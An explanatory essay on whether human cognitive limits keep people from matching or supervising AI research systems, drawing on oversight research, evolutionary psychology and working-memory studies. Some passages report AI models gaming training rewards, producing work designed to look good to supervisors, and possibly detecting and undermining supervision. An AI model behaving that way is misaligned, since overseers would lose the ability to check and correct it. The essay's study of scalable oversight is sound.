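# Whether human cognitive limits prevent people from matching or supervising AI research systems

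## The argument that people cannot keep up with AI research systems

An AI research system is an AI model, or a team of models, that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments or proves mathematical results with little human help. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) cites some that proposed chemical syntheses later validated by laboratory experiments, and others that built machine-learning pipelines better than those of human experts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concluded in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the components needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already existed. Clark added that if current trends continue, models may supply the creative ideas too.

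This progress raises the questions of whether people can still do research as well as AI systems, and whether they can check what the systems produce and stop them when they go wrong. Some people argue that humans can do neither, because problems other than research shaped the human mind, while developers can train an AI system on research itself.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and two conclusions.

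1. Evolution shaped human cognition for tasks other than research.
2. That history left limits on human thinking which training and tools do not remove.
3. Developers can train AI systems directly on research, and such systems lack those limits.

First conclusion: AI research systems will outperform people at research.

4. Supervising research takes about as much ability as doing it.
5. No procedure and no help from other AI systems makes up the shortfall.

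Second conclusion: people cannot supervise AI research systems.

The list reconstructs the argument from the work of different writers, most of whom accept some of its steps and ignore or reject others. Premise 3 could almost establish the first conclusion by itself. For example, we can see that a pocket calculator beats people at long division without a theory of human evolution. Premises 1 and 2 add a reason to think that people cannot close the gap by studying harder or buying better software.

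The second conclusion requires further premises. Even if AI research systems outperform everyone, people become unable to supervise them only if checking the work is about as hard as doing it and nothing compensates for the ability people lack. Someone who rejects premise 4 or premise 5 can therefore accept the first conclusion and deny the second.

### Who has asserted which parts

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined the first conclusion coming true in *Catching crumbs from the table* (Chiang, 2000), a short story for the journal *Nature*. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, he renamed it *The Evolution of Human Science* for a 2002 collection. The story is written in the voice of a scientific journal whose editors have received no report of original research for twenty-five years. "Metahumans" do all the science at the frontier and share their findings by "digital neural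 transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work by deciphering translated papers, taking devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and observing metahuman laboratories from a distance.

The superior minds in the story are modified humans, and no AI appears. No adult can catch up with them, because the gene therapy that makes a metahuman works only on an embryo whose nervous system has not begun to form. This is an extreme form of premise 2, and Chiang stipulates it without arguing for it. No one in the story tries to supervise the metahumans. The human scientists want to understand the new science but have no say over it, and the narrator sees no danger in that. The story illustrates the first conclusion vividly but does not support premises 4 and 5.

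Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of a new safety team at OpenAI, made a claim close to the second conclusion in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. They wrote that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". They were referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Leike and Sutskever expected that people would be unable to do this for much smarter systems. In a footnote, they added that other conditions could also stop holding. For example, current models are unable to detect and undermine supervision during training, but future models might be able to.

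The same announcement also set out a plan, with a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Leike and Sutskever proposed to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and to build an automated researcher of roughly human level that would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intent. So they asserted the second conclusion for people working unaided, but their plan relied on premise 5 being false. The announcement does not appeal to evolution.

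Leike (2022) had already rejected premise 4 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, arguing that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains, probably including alignment research. Leike also predicted that language models would eventually outperform people at any text task of limited length in those people's own line of work. Leike thus accepted something near the first conclusion but denied the step from there to the second.

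By January 2026 Leike, who now leads a safety team at Anthropic (Transformer, *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*), had grown still more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argued that people need to build and check only a system about as good as themselves at alignment research, not a superintelligence. They can read such a system's work because it is in their own field. Leike acknowledged that this hope is time-limited, because a lot of current methods will stop working in the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks.

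Other writers come closer to the argument as stated. In Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a contributor to the 2023 announcement, compared people supervising superhuman AI to first graders supervising adults with several doctorates, which assumes premise 4. On premise 5, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that, without a mature science of AI, building an institution that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones is prohibitively difficult. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), are more guarded in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider human judgement "fundamentally limited" and doubt that existing procedures for supplementing it are enough, but they treat the matter as an open research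 problem and propose experiments.

### How developers train a model to do research

Premise 3 is partly a claim about engineering. Training for research has two broad stages, and the first is learning from text. A language model is a program with very many adjustable values, called parameters. Training software gives the model a passage, the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. By repeating this over a vast body of books, papers and code, the model learns much of what its sources contain. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes AI as "grown more than designed" because it results from repeating one simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Pachocki also believes that machine intelligence is now starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, which is most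 of the first conclusion.

A model can learn from text what researchers wrote, but not whether an experiment of its own would work. To teach it that, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and the training software receives a score for how well it did. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes research tasks for this purpose, each with a problem in ordinary language, a dataset description, starter code, and an evaluator that turns any submission into a single number.

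Yang and colleagues set out the usual loop. The model works on a problem over several rounds inside an isolated computing environment and submits a solution. Software runs the solution and gives it a score, *r*, between 0 and 1. The model makes *n* separate attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each score with the average of the group:

*Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n*

The result, *Aᵢ*, is the "advantage" of attempt *i*. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.45 and the advantages are −0.25, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.35. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the model's choices in the fourth attempt more likely and its choices in the other three less likely, with the largest reduction for the first attempt. Then it moves to the next problem.

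Developers can apply the same method to judgement as well as to experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that receives a research goal and two ideas, reasons about them, and earns a reward for correctly predicting which idea did better in practice. With reinforcement learning alone, the model gamed the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers had to start it off with a small set of worked examples.

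The first half of premise 3 is true fairly literally, since developers do train models on research, using its outcomes as the training signal. A human scientist may wait months for the result of one project. Even if the systems lack human limits, as the second half claims, they have others. One is that experiments take machine time however fast the model runs. Yang and colleagues found that running the solutions, each in its own environment, was the bottleneck in training. They sped training up three to four times by having a language model predict most of the results and doing real runs for only about a tenth of the groups. Such predictions have systematic errors, and the paper's mathematical analysis shows that uncorrected errors leave a shortfall that further training cannot remove. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever its evaluator scores highly, including work the evaluator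 scores highly by mistake.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

How well the training loop works therefore depends on whether anyone can write a good evaluator. In November 2024, Leike proposed the terms "crisp" and "fuzzy" to describe tasks on a personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has a clear criterion of success, as when a checker can verify a proof or a program must pass a test. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies for its field, has no clear criterion, and competent experts may disagree about the answer.

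Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which anyone can do even though a precise rule is difficult to write down. They use the phrase "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" only for those where human judgement is systematically flawed.

The known gains of AI research systems tend to be in tasks whose results are easy to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models which work through intermediate steps before answering have improved most visibly in mathematics, coding and science, where graders are comparatively easy to build. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude beat two human researchers on a research problem, but the company had chosen that problem because it had a single objective measure of success. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that most alignment problems are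 not as neat. The argument that people cannot keep up is therefore stronger for proofs and test scores than for deciding what is worth studying or what a result means.

### Matching and supervising

A person matches an AI research system by producing research as good as the system's, at comparable speed and cost. A person supervises the system by judging its work accurately enough to correct, redirect or stop it in time to prevent damage.

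A sprinting coach can supervise an athlete without being able to match them. A sixty-year-old coach who could not run 100 metres in anything like ten seconds can still time the run, see that the athlete rises too early out of the blocks, and call off the session if a hamstring looks tight. But the coach relies on a stopwatch and a clear view of the track, and would be in a much weaker position with only the athlete's own account of the times.

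Checking is not always easier than doing, either. Leike's 2022 list of exceptions includes signatures, since a person can sign their name in a second but a stranger may struggle to authenticate it. Premise 4 is false for sprinting but looks true, or even understated, for signatures. Evidence is needed to determine where research falls between them.

### How supervision can fail

Researchers call the search for ways to supervise very capable systems scalable oversight, and the meaning of the term has shifted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "scalable supervision" for the problem of supervising an AI system whose objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform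 people at most of the skills a task requires. They wanted methods that would keep giving reliable labels, rewards or criticism after models passed human level. To test such methods early, they proposed tasks on which a model beats the lay people supervising it but not the experts, who can judge the outcome afterwards.

Later work raises both concerns again. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the need for scalable oversight to the expense of frequent human evaluation and to behaviour too complex to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues add that people may evaluate the work carefully and still reach the wrong verdict. These are separate ways for supervision to fail, and they need different remedies.

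AI research systems can produce more work than people have time to review. In the Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude did a total of 800 hours of research in five days. A reviewer who works eight hours a day has 40 hours in that time, or three minutes for each hour of the systems' work. Much of this work could go unread even if the reviewer were able to understand all of it. People may therefore be unable to supervise a system that is no better than they are but much faster, even if the first conclusion is false. More reviewers would help, as would checking a random sample, provided that serious mistakes are not rare.

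**Output too hard to understand.** In this case, people have enough time to check the work but cannot understand it. Anthropic raises the possibility that models could write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, or produce an "alien science" whose ideas people cannot verify. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that future arguments may rest on concepts that have no human counterpart. Chiang's scientists face this problem, and it is the failure that best fits premises 2 and 4. A remedy would have to make the work understandable, either by explaining it better or by splitting it into pieces that a person can follow. According to premise 5, no such remedy is sufficient.

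**Human judgement can be systematically wrong.** A reviewer who has enough time and follows every step can still approve work that is wrong, and every other reviewer can make the same mistake. Training can make this more likely, because if a model is rewarded for human approval, the errors that survive training are those that people tend to miss. A reader's comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* described the worry as "something designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Extra reviewers do not help when they share the misjudgement, and a clearer explanation may only make the wrong answer more persuasive. This can happen even when the system is no better than people at research. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, whether the work is done by human researchers or by AI systems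 trained on human data.

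## Whether human minds were shaped for tasks unlike research

The best-known evidence for premise 1, that evolution shaped human cognition for tasks other than research, is Moravec's paradox. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that chess, calculus and logic are hard for people and easy for computers, while walking, catching a ball and recognising a face are easy for people and extremely hard for computers.

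### Moravec's paradox

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, traced the difference to natural selection. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that were better at finding food, escaping danger and protecting their young left more descendants, and all of this depended on seeing and moving well, not on long multiplication. Moravec estimated that when a person calculates, tens of billions of neurons process only about one digit a second. Rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the same brain would outperform an early computer about a millionfold. The retina, by contrast, is two centimetres wide and checks a million regions of an image for edges and movement ten times a second. A computer needs more than a billion instructions a second to do the same.

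Moravec's earlier essay *The Universal Robot* gives a good example of the human weakness. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, but he made a mistake that spoiled every digit after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits.

Research seems more like arithmetic than vision, in that evolution has had little time to improve human ability at it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) estimates that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to optimise vision, but only hundreds of thousands for the abilities peculiar to humans. Age alone cannot explain which abilities humans perform well compared with computers, according to *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a 2025 essay from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Communication is also old, yet computers exchange information much faster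 than people do. Epoch AI argues that evolution optimises an ability well only if the ability is old and has made a large difference to reproduction. Communicating well brings little advantage to an animal whose companions do it badly, so there was little selection for it until human culture took off. General reasoning is too recent to have been well optimised. Epoch AI therefore expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, to be automated relatively early, and surgery and plumbing later.

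The essay also proposes that the less people differ in an ability, the more strongly selection has worked on it. Almost everyone can walk across a room, which suggests strong selection, but the best mathematicians may be many times better than the typical person, which suggests weak selection. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the same idea to American jobs, using variation in human performance as a proxy for how far evolution has optimised people for a task.

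Moravec's paradox has held up fairly well. *NeuroAI and Beyond* notes that AI systems pass medical licensing exams and write software, while the most capable robot in a typical household in 2026 was a vacuum cleaner that regularly needed human help. This fits premise 1 but doesn't prove it, because evolution is not the only possible explanation. Epoch AI names the supply of training data as a second influence, and the internet holds a vast amount of text and code but hardly any record of what a hand feels when it cracks an egg. That might be the main reason machines are good at programming. The variation measure has a similar weakness, because researchers also differ in training, equipment and luck. Epoch AI recommends comparing people with equal training time, but its evidence about researchers is anecdotal.

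### What natural selection had time to do

A more direct argument for premise 1 comes from the speed of natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a standard result from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of *s* in a population of *N*. If it spreads to everyone, the expected number of generations is:

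*t* = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

A mutation with a 3% advantage would take 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread through a population of 500,000. At 20 years per generation, that is 17,500 years, while modern experimental science is about 400 years old, or 20 generations. The mutation also has only about a 6% chance (2*s*) of spreading at all. Selection works faster on gene variants that are already common, but it would still require good scientists to have more children than other people. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of the last century, had one child.

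Premise 1 is almost certainly true if taken literally, because nobody's ancestors survived by being good at research. The argument depends on whether the abilities that did help them survive are poorly suited to research.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, thought that evolved abilities are narrow. He described the mind as a bundle of special-purpose programs for things such as spatial relations, emotional expressions, contagion and the mechanics of objects. His "iron law" is that a program which makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes them stupid about others. Programs persisted if they regulated behaviour in ways that produced descendants, and they did not have to solve problems in general. Tooby concluded that evolution had explored only a tiny subset of the possible programs and that engineers could build quite different minds.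 Yudkowsky makes a similar point about freely rotating wheels, which are efficient but very rare in living things because few intermediate forms are useful, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it.

This supports the part of premise 3 that says AI systems can lack human limits. But the iron law, if true, would apply to machines too. Tooby took it to mean that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists, and that more hardware would not produce one. Since then, developers have used much the same training recipe to produce models that write code, prove theorems and translate. The strong form of the law looks wrong for machines, which makes it harder to assume that it holds for brains.

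Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human minds are narrow without relying on the claim that the mind is made of separate programs. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is good by human standards, they argue, but it is not especially difficult to write a program that plays far better. They also report a reply from Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a brain is general in the sense that a universal computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

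Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention. In Yudkowsky's earlier example of this point, someone who cannot understand linear algebra could, with endless paper and patience, simulate by hand a machine that reproduces von Neumann's thinking, and would still not understand linear algebra. So being general in principle is little help to a researcher with a deadline. Still, chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so Carlsen's defeats do not show how well people cope with open questions.

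### Learning within a lifetime

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that evolution produced people's skills only indirectly, by producing a brain that learns them afresh in each life. Quintin Pope developed this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), where he was arguing against a different claim, that AI systems will become more capable as suddenly as humans did. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two learning updates a second. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates over 20 years, while natural selection takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes into the shared culture, that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

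Epoch AI puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes of information and the brain at around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each connection would take 100 terabytes, 250,000 times what the genome holds. Genes therefore cannot specify what a physicist knows, and have room only for the brain's general layout, its rules for learning and some basic instincts.

Pope adds that people became good at so many things because each generation improved the "training data" of the next, a process he partly identifies with science. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the wider case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people are not especially good at solving unfamiliar problems alone, and he collects cases of European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861, had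 been eating nardoo, a fern that harms people who do not prepare it properly. The Aboriginal people nearby knew how to prepare it, although probably no single person had worked out the whole method or why it was necessary.

Experiments with children are consistent with this view. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others. If selection favoured learning from others, it favoured an ability that research depends on heavily, since scientists learn most of what they know from other scientists.

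However, AI systems also learn from this cultural inheritance. The books, papers and code they are trained on make up a large part of the written record of human culture, and one model can process far more of it than any person can read. Henrich's evidence suggests that people are better prepared for research than premise 1 implies, but it does not show that they will keep an advantage over AI systems trained on that record.

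People also start learning with some assumptions already in place. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) reviews evidence that people have a basic understanding of several domains at a very young age. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and it includes the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form: evolution set people's starting assumptions and the physical limits on their memory and speed, but did not fix most of what they learn.

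### Old abilities in new uses

People can learn to read even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for reading. Yet skilled readers of different scripts use nearly the same small region on the underside of the left hemisphere to recognise words. Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist, argues in *Reading in the Brain* (2009) that this region evolved to recognise objects and faces and that learning to read puts it to a new use, a process he calls neuronal recycling. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults who had learned to read in childhood, later in life or not at all. In better readers, the region responded more strongly to written words and slightly less strongly to faces.

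The visual system's old function still affects children who are learning to write. It tends to treat mirror images as the same thing, because a cup is the same cup when it faces the other way, and many of these children confuse *b* with *d*. Nearly all of them outgrow it. Adults can read several words a second with a visual system that evolved for other purposes, so people can do a task very well even if it played no part in their evolution.

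Research may be less new to human minds than reading is. In *The Roots of Scientific Reasoning* (2002), the philosopher Peter Carruthers drew on Louis Liebenberg's studies of hunters in the Kalahari. From a few scuffed prints, a tracker might guess that an animal is tired and heading for shade, work out where fresh signs should be if that is right, and go to look. If there are none, the tracker has to revise the guess. Trackers also argue with each other about rival readings of the same marks. Carruthers concluded that scientific reasoning is continuous with this sort of thinking, and with the everyday search for hidden causes when a child falls ill or a neighbour behaves oddly. Wynn and Coolidge (2008) argue from archaeological evidence that a better ability to plan and strategise set *Homo sapiens* apart from Neanderthals. Any long research project also needs this ability.

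Tracking resembles research only in part. A tracker reasons about a familiar kind of animal and usually finds out the same day whether the guess was right. Someone studying a neural network with billions of parameters lacks that familiarity, and an effect may be too small to detect without statistics. Premise 1 therefore looks true for long exact derivations and reasoning about probabilities, but doubtful for forming hypotheses and thinking of ways to test them.

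### Producing arguments and evaluating them

Another evolutionary theory is more relevant to whether people can supervise AI research systems than to whether they can match them. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and decide whether to believe what they are told. Speakers benefit from finding support for their own side, and listeners benefit from rejecting bad arguments. The theory therefore predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments but fairly demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

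Some experiments support this idea. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) asked people to give reasons for their answers to logic problems, and later showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who did not recognize the argument as their own rejected it, and they rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones.

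If Mercier and Sperber are right, evolution prepared people better for checking research than for producing it. Someone could then accept premise 1 as a reason to expect AI systems to outperform people, and still hope that people can supervise them.

This would be a lot to conclude from a disputed theory, though. Reasoning can be useful without an audience, as when a tracker has to infer alone where an animal went. The selection task is also crisp, because the right answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it, so the results may not carry over to fuzzy tasks.

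Another difficulty is that the theory describes speakers and listeners who evolved together and are about equally able. An AI system that has learned from very large numbers of human ratings which arguments people accept could be more persuasive than any speaker listeners have had to resist.

### Natural selection and AI training compared

The argument that people cannot keep up gets much of its appeal from the contrast between evolution, which shaped people to survive, and developers, who shape AI systems to do research. Pope's objection suggests that this is the wrong comparison, because the closest human counterpart to training a model is a scientist's education, not evolution.

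| | Natural selection | A scientist's education | Training an AI system on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What changes** | How common each gene variant is | Connections in one brain | The model's parameters |
| **Feedback** | Number of surviving offspring | Criticism from teachers and colleagues, results of experiments | A score from an evaluator |
| **Trials** | One per life | Perhaps a few dozen projects in a career | As many as the computing budget allows, many at once |
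| **What successors receive** | Genes, but nothing their parents learned | Whatever teaching and writing convey | An exact copy of everything the model learned |

A doctoral student also trains on research and adjusts to its results, but a model gets more attempts, and developers can copy it as often as they like once it is trained. Much of a great experimenter's skill is lost when they retire. Developers usually train each new generation of models from scratch, as Pope notes, but they use much more computing power than they did for the last one.

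The student's one advantage is better feedback. A supervisor can point to the third step of an analysis and explain why it is wrong. The training loop from the previous section gives each attempt a single score and makes all of the model's choices in that attempt more or less likely together, so it discourages even the good choices in a failed attempt. Natural selection is cruder still, because a lifetime of decisions counts only through the number of offspring. Many trials can make up for poor feedback when each one is inexpensive, but experiments in biology or on very large models are expensive.

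The counterpart to evolution in AI is the work of choosing how a model is built and how it learns. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who argued that these two processes select for different things. Chimpanzee evolution was not selecting mainly for science, technology or the accumulation of culture, so it could have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them. Christiano expected developers to select for usefulness throughout. This argument supports premise 3 better than the training loop alone does, because it applies to the design of the learner as well as to what it learns.

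But developers train AI systems on stand-ins for research rather than on research itself. Models learn first to predict text and then to score well on graded tasks. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists parts of a researcher's work that could be made into graded tasks, such as hunting for bugs, spotting anomalies in data and monitoring experiments. Labels or reward functions for these are easy to generate, and automating them seems easier than automating the full research process. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* warns that developers could therefore neglect other skills, as evolution did, by optimising whichever measurable tasks seem to require intelligence and hoping that the resulting skills carry over to everything else. In that case, a model's ability to choose good research questions would be a by-product of its training, much as a scientist's is a by-product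 of evolution.

The tasks used to train a model are much closer to AI research than the tasks that shaped human minds. A model may be trained to find bugs in a training program, which is part of AI research, while human ancestors had to escape leopards. However, a model can sometimes get a high score for work that only looks good, whereas an animal can't survive a leopard by only appearing to escape. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for tasks with clear criteria for success.

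### How much follows from premise 1

If premise 1 is true without qualification, it gives a reason to think that human research ability has room for improvement, because no process has pushed it towards its limit. But the premise doesn't establish how much room, and Yudkowsky's examples leave the amount very uncertain. By a crude estimate, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second, about 3.6 million times fewer. People use their brains even less efficiently when multiplying whole numbers. Yudkowsky guesses that scientists at their best fall somewhere between these two cases, which still allows for almost any gap. He also finds it remarkable that Kasparov could compete with the computer Deep Blue at all, given how few moves a person can examine in a second.

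An ability can therefore be strong without having been selected for, and selection for an ability does not guarantee that people stay ahead of machines at it. Human ancestors walked and ran for millions of years, yet even a cheap car is faster than any runner. Vision has been under selection the longest, but Epoch AI notes that in the 2010s algorithms matched people at outlining the objects in a photograph. Even if people had evolved specifically to do research, a machine could still do it faster.

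Evolution also left people with at least one advantage in research. Current AI systems use more computing power than a brain and much more data, yet they are not superhuman at everything, so Epoch AI infers that brains must have better algorithms for some tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* attributes part of the difference to people learning better from limited data. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* suggests that humans evolved to specialise in recognising and communicating patterns in sparse data. This ability could matter a good deal at the edge of a field, where there may be only three or four relevant experiments. The advantage may not last, since Epoch AI expects that paying people to produce data and generating it artificially can probably make up for the shortage.

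Comparing how people and AI systems do on the same problem, as Anthropic did with Claude, is a more reliable way to test the first conclusion than arguing from evolution. The results of such a comparison don't depend on whether premise 1 is true. The evolutionary argument is more useful for kinds of research that no one has yet found a way to score, though it offers only a rough guess about which of these people will continue to do better than AI systems.

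## What limits human thinking has, and which can be overcome

Premise 2 is that evolution left limits on human thinking that training and tools do not remove. The proposed limits are on how much people can keep in mind at once, how fast they can think, and what they can understand at all. Practice gets around the memory limit to a surprising extent. Nothing has yet made people think much faster, and nobody has shown that any scientific truth is permanently beyond human understanding.

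### Keeping several things in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep available while thinking. A simple test is to read out a list once and ask the person to repeat it in order. Most people can repeat about seven digits. In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller (1956) asked what sets that number.

One theory was that memory holds a fixed amount of information, measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so someone who can remember seven digits holds about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if the theory were right, that person could remember only two or three such words.

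A researcher named Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item a second. People could recall about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), which contain nine bits of information, or about five words, which contain 50 bits. From digits to words, the information recalled rose more than fivefold, while the number of items fell by less than half. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of "chunks", or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

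People can remember more by learning to group items into bigger chunks. A beginner in Morse code hears each dot and dash separately, but later hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. Sidney Smith, a psychologist, taught volunteers to group binary digits and give each group a name. In groups of three, the sequence 101000100111001110 becomes 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which is short enough for almost anyone to remember. Five or ten minutes of study helped every volunteer, though less than Smith expected. He then drilled himself for much longer and could repeat about 40 binary digits without a mistake.

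The limit looks even tighter when people cannot group things. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that prevented grouping and silent rehearsal, for instance by making people repeat one word while the list appeared. People retained three to five chunks, about four on average. The twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks (FBI, CBS, IBM, IRS) to someone who knows American institutions, but too many to hold for someone who doesn't. In a later experiment by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people recalled about three chunks whether these were single words or well-learned pairs.

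Psychologists still dispute the size of the limit and its explanation. Cowan lists seven rival views, including one that memories fade with time rather than run out of room. Research discussed in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* found that recall tends to get worse as chunks get bigger, even when their number stays the same, possibly because some chunks break up. But none of the rival views implies that people can hold a hundred unrelated items in mind at once, so premise 2 doesn't depend on which is right.

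Steve Faloon, a student with an ordinary memory, learned to recall long strings of digits by grouping them. K. Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained him for 20 months, and by 1980 his span had risen from seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and stored the digits as running times, so 3492 became a mile in 3 minutes 49.2 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his span fell to about six. Chase and Herbert Simon had earlier found the same pattern in chess. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could replace far more pieces than a beginner could, but the advantage nearly vanished when the pieces were placed randomly.

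Training leaves working memory about as small as it was, but it teaches people to group information in one subject into bigger chunks. A chemist sees a benzene ring where a beginner sees six carbon atoms and six hydrogens. Most expertise depends on getting around the limit this way, but chunking is least useful for unfamiliar material, which is what research produces.

Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) tested people who were used to reading statistical results, using graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others. For example, a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones might depend on the flavour, icing and richness. People did clearly worse with four interacting factors than with three, and with five they were guessing. If an AI research system found that a drug's effect depended on five factors at once, even a trained statistician might not be able to grasp the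 whole pattern from a graph.

### How fast people think

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second, at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

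2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter by counting the typist's choices. The typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them. The typist's yawns and the force on each key do not count because they do not change the text.

Slow fingers do not explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds on the inspection, which comes to 11.8 bits a second with very little movement. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities:

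| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" is a loose description of a list that runs from 5 to 50 bits a second. Zheng and Meister are comparing behaviour with the senses, and the cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. A factor of five therefore makes little difference to the puzzle of where all that information goes.

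The rate gives a rough idea of how much can pass through one scientist's mind. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 working hours:

80,000 hours × 3,600 s/hour × 10 bits/s = 2.88 billion bits ≈ 0.36 gigabytes

For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion fragments of words. At four characters a fragment and one bit a character, that is about 7,500 gigabytes, which would take a person more than 20,000 careers to take in. This overstates the model's advantage, since a model does not retain most of the text and people learn more from each page. Still, no scientist can catch up by reading more, because even at 50 bits a second the text would take over 4,000 careers.

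### What the speed estimate leaves out

One objection is that the estimate counts only a person's output, while the brain may process much more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that turning one face of a Rubik's cube involves grip, balance, touch and dozens of small corrections, yet counts as a single choice. Jiang says it is an open empirical question whether the brain also has a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

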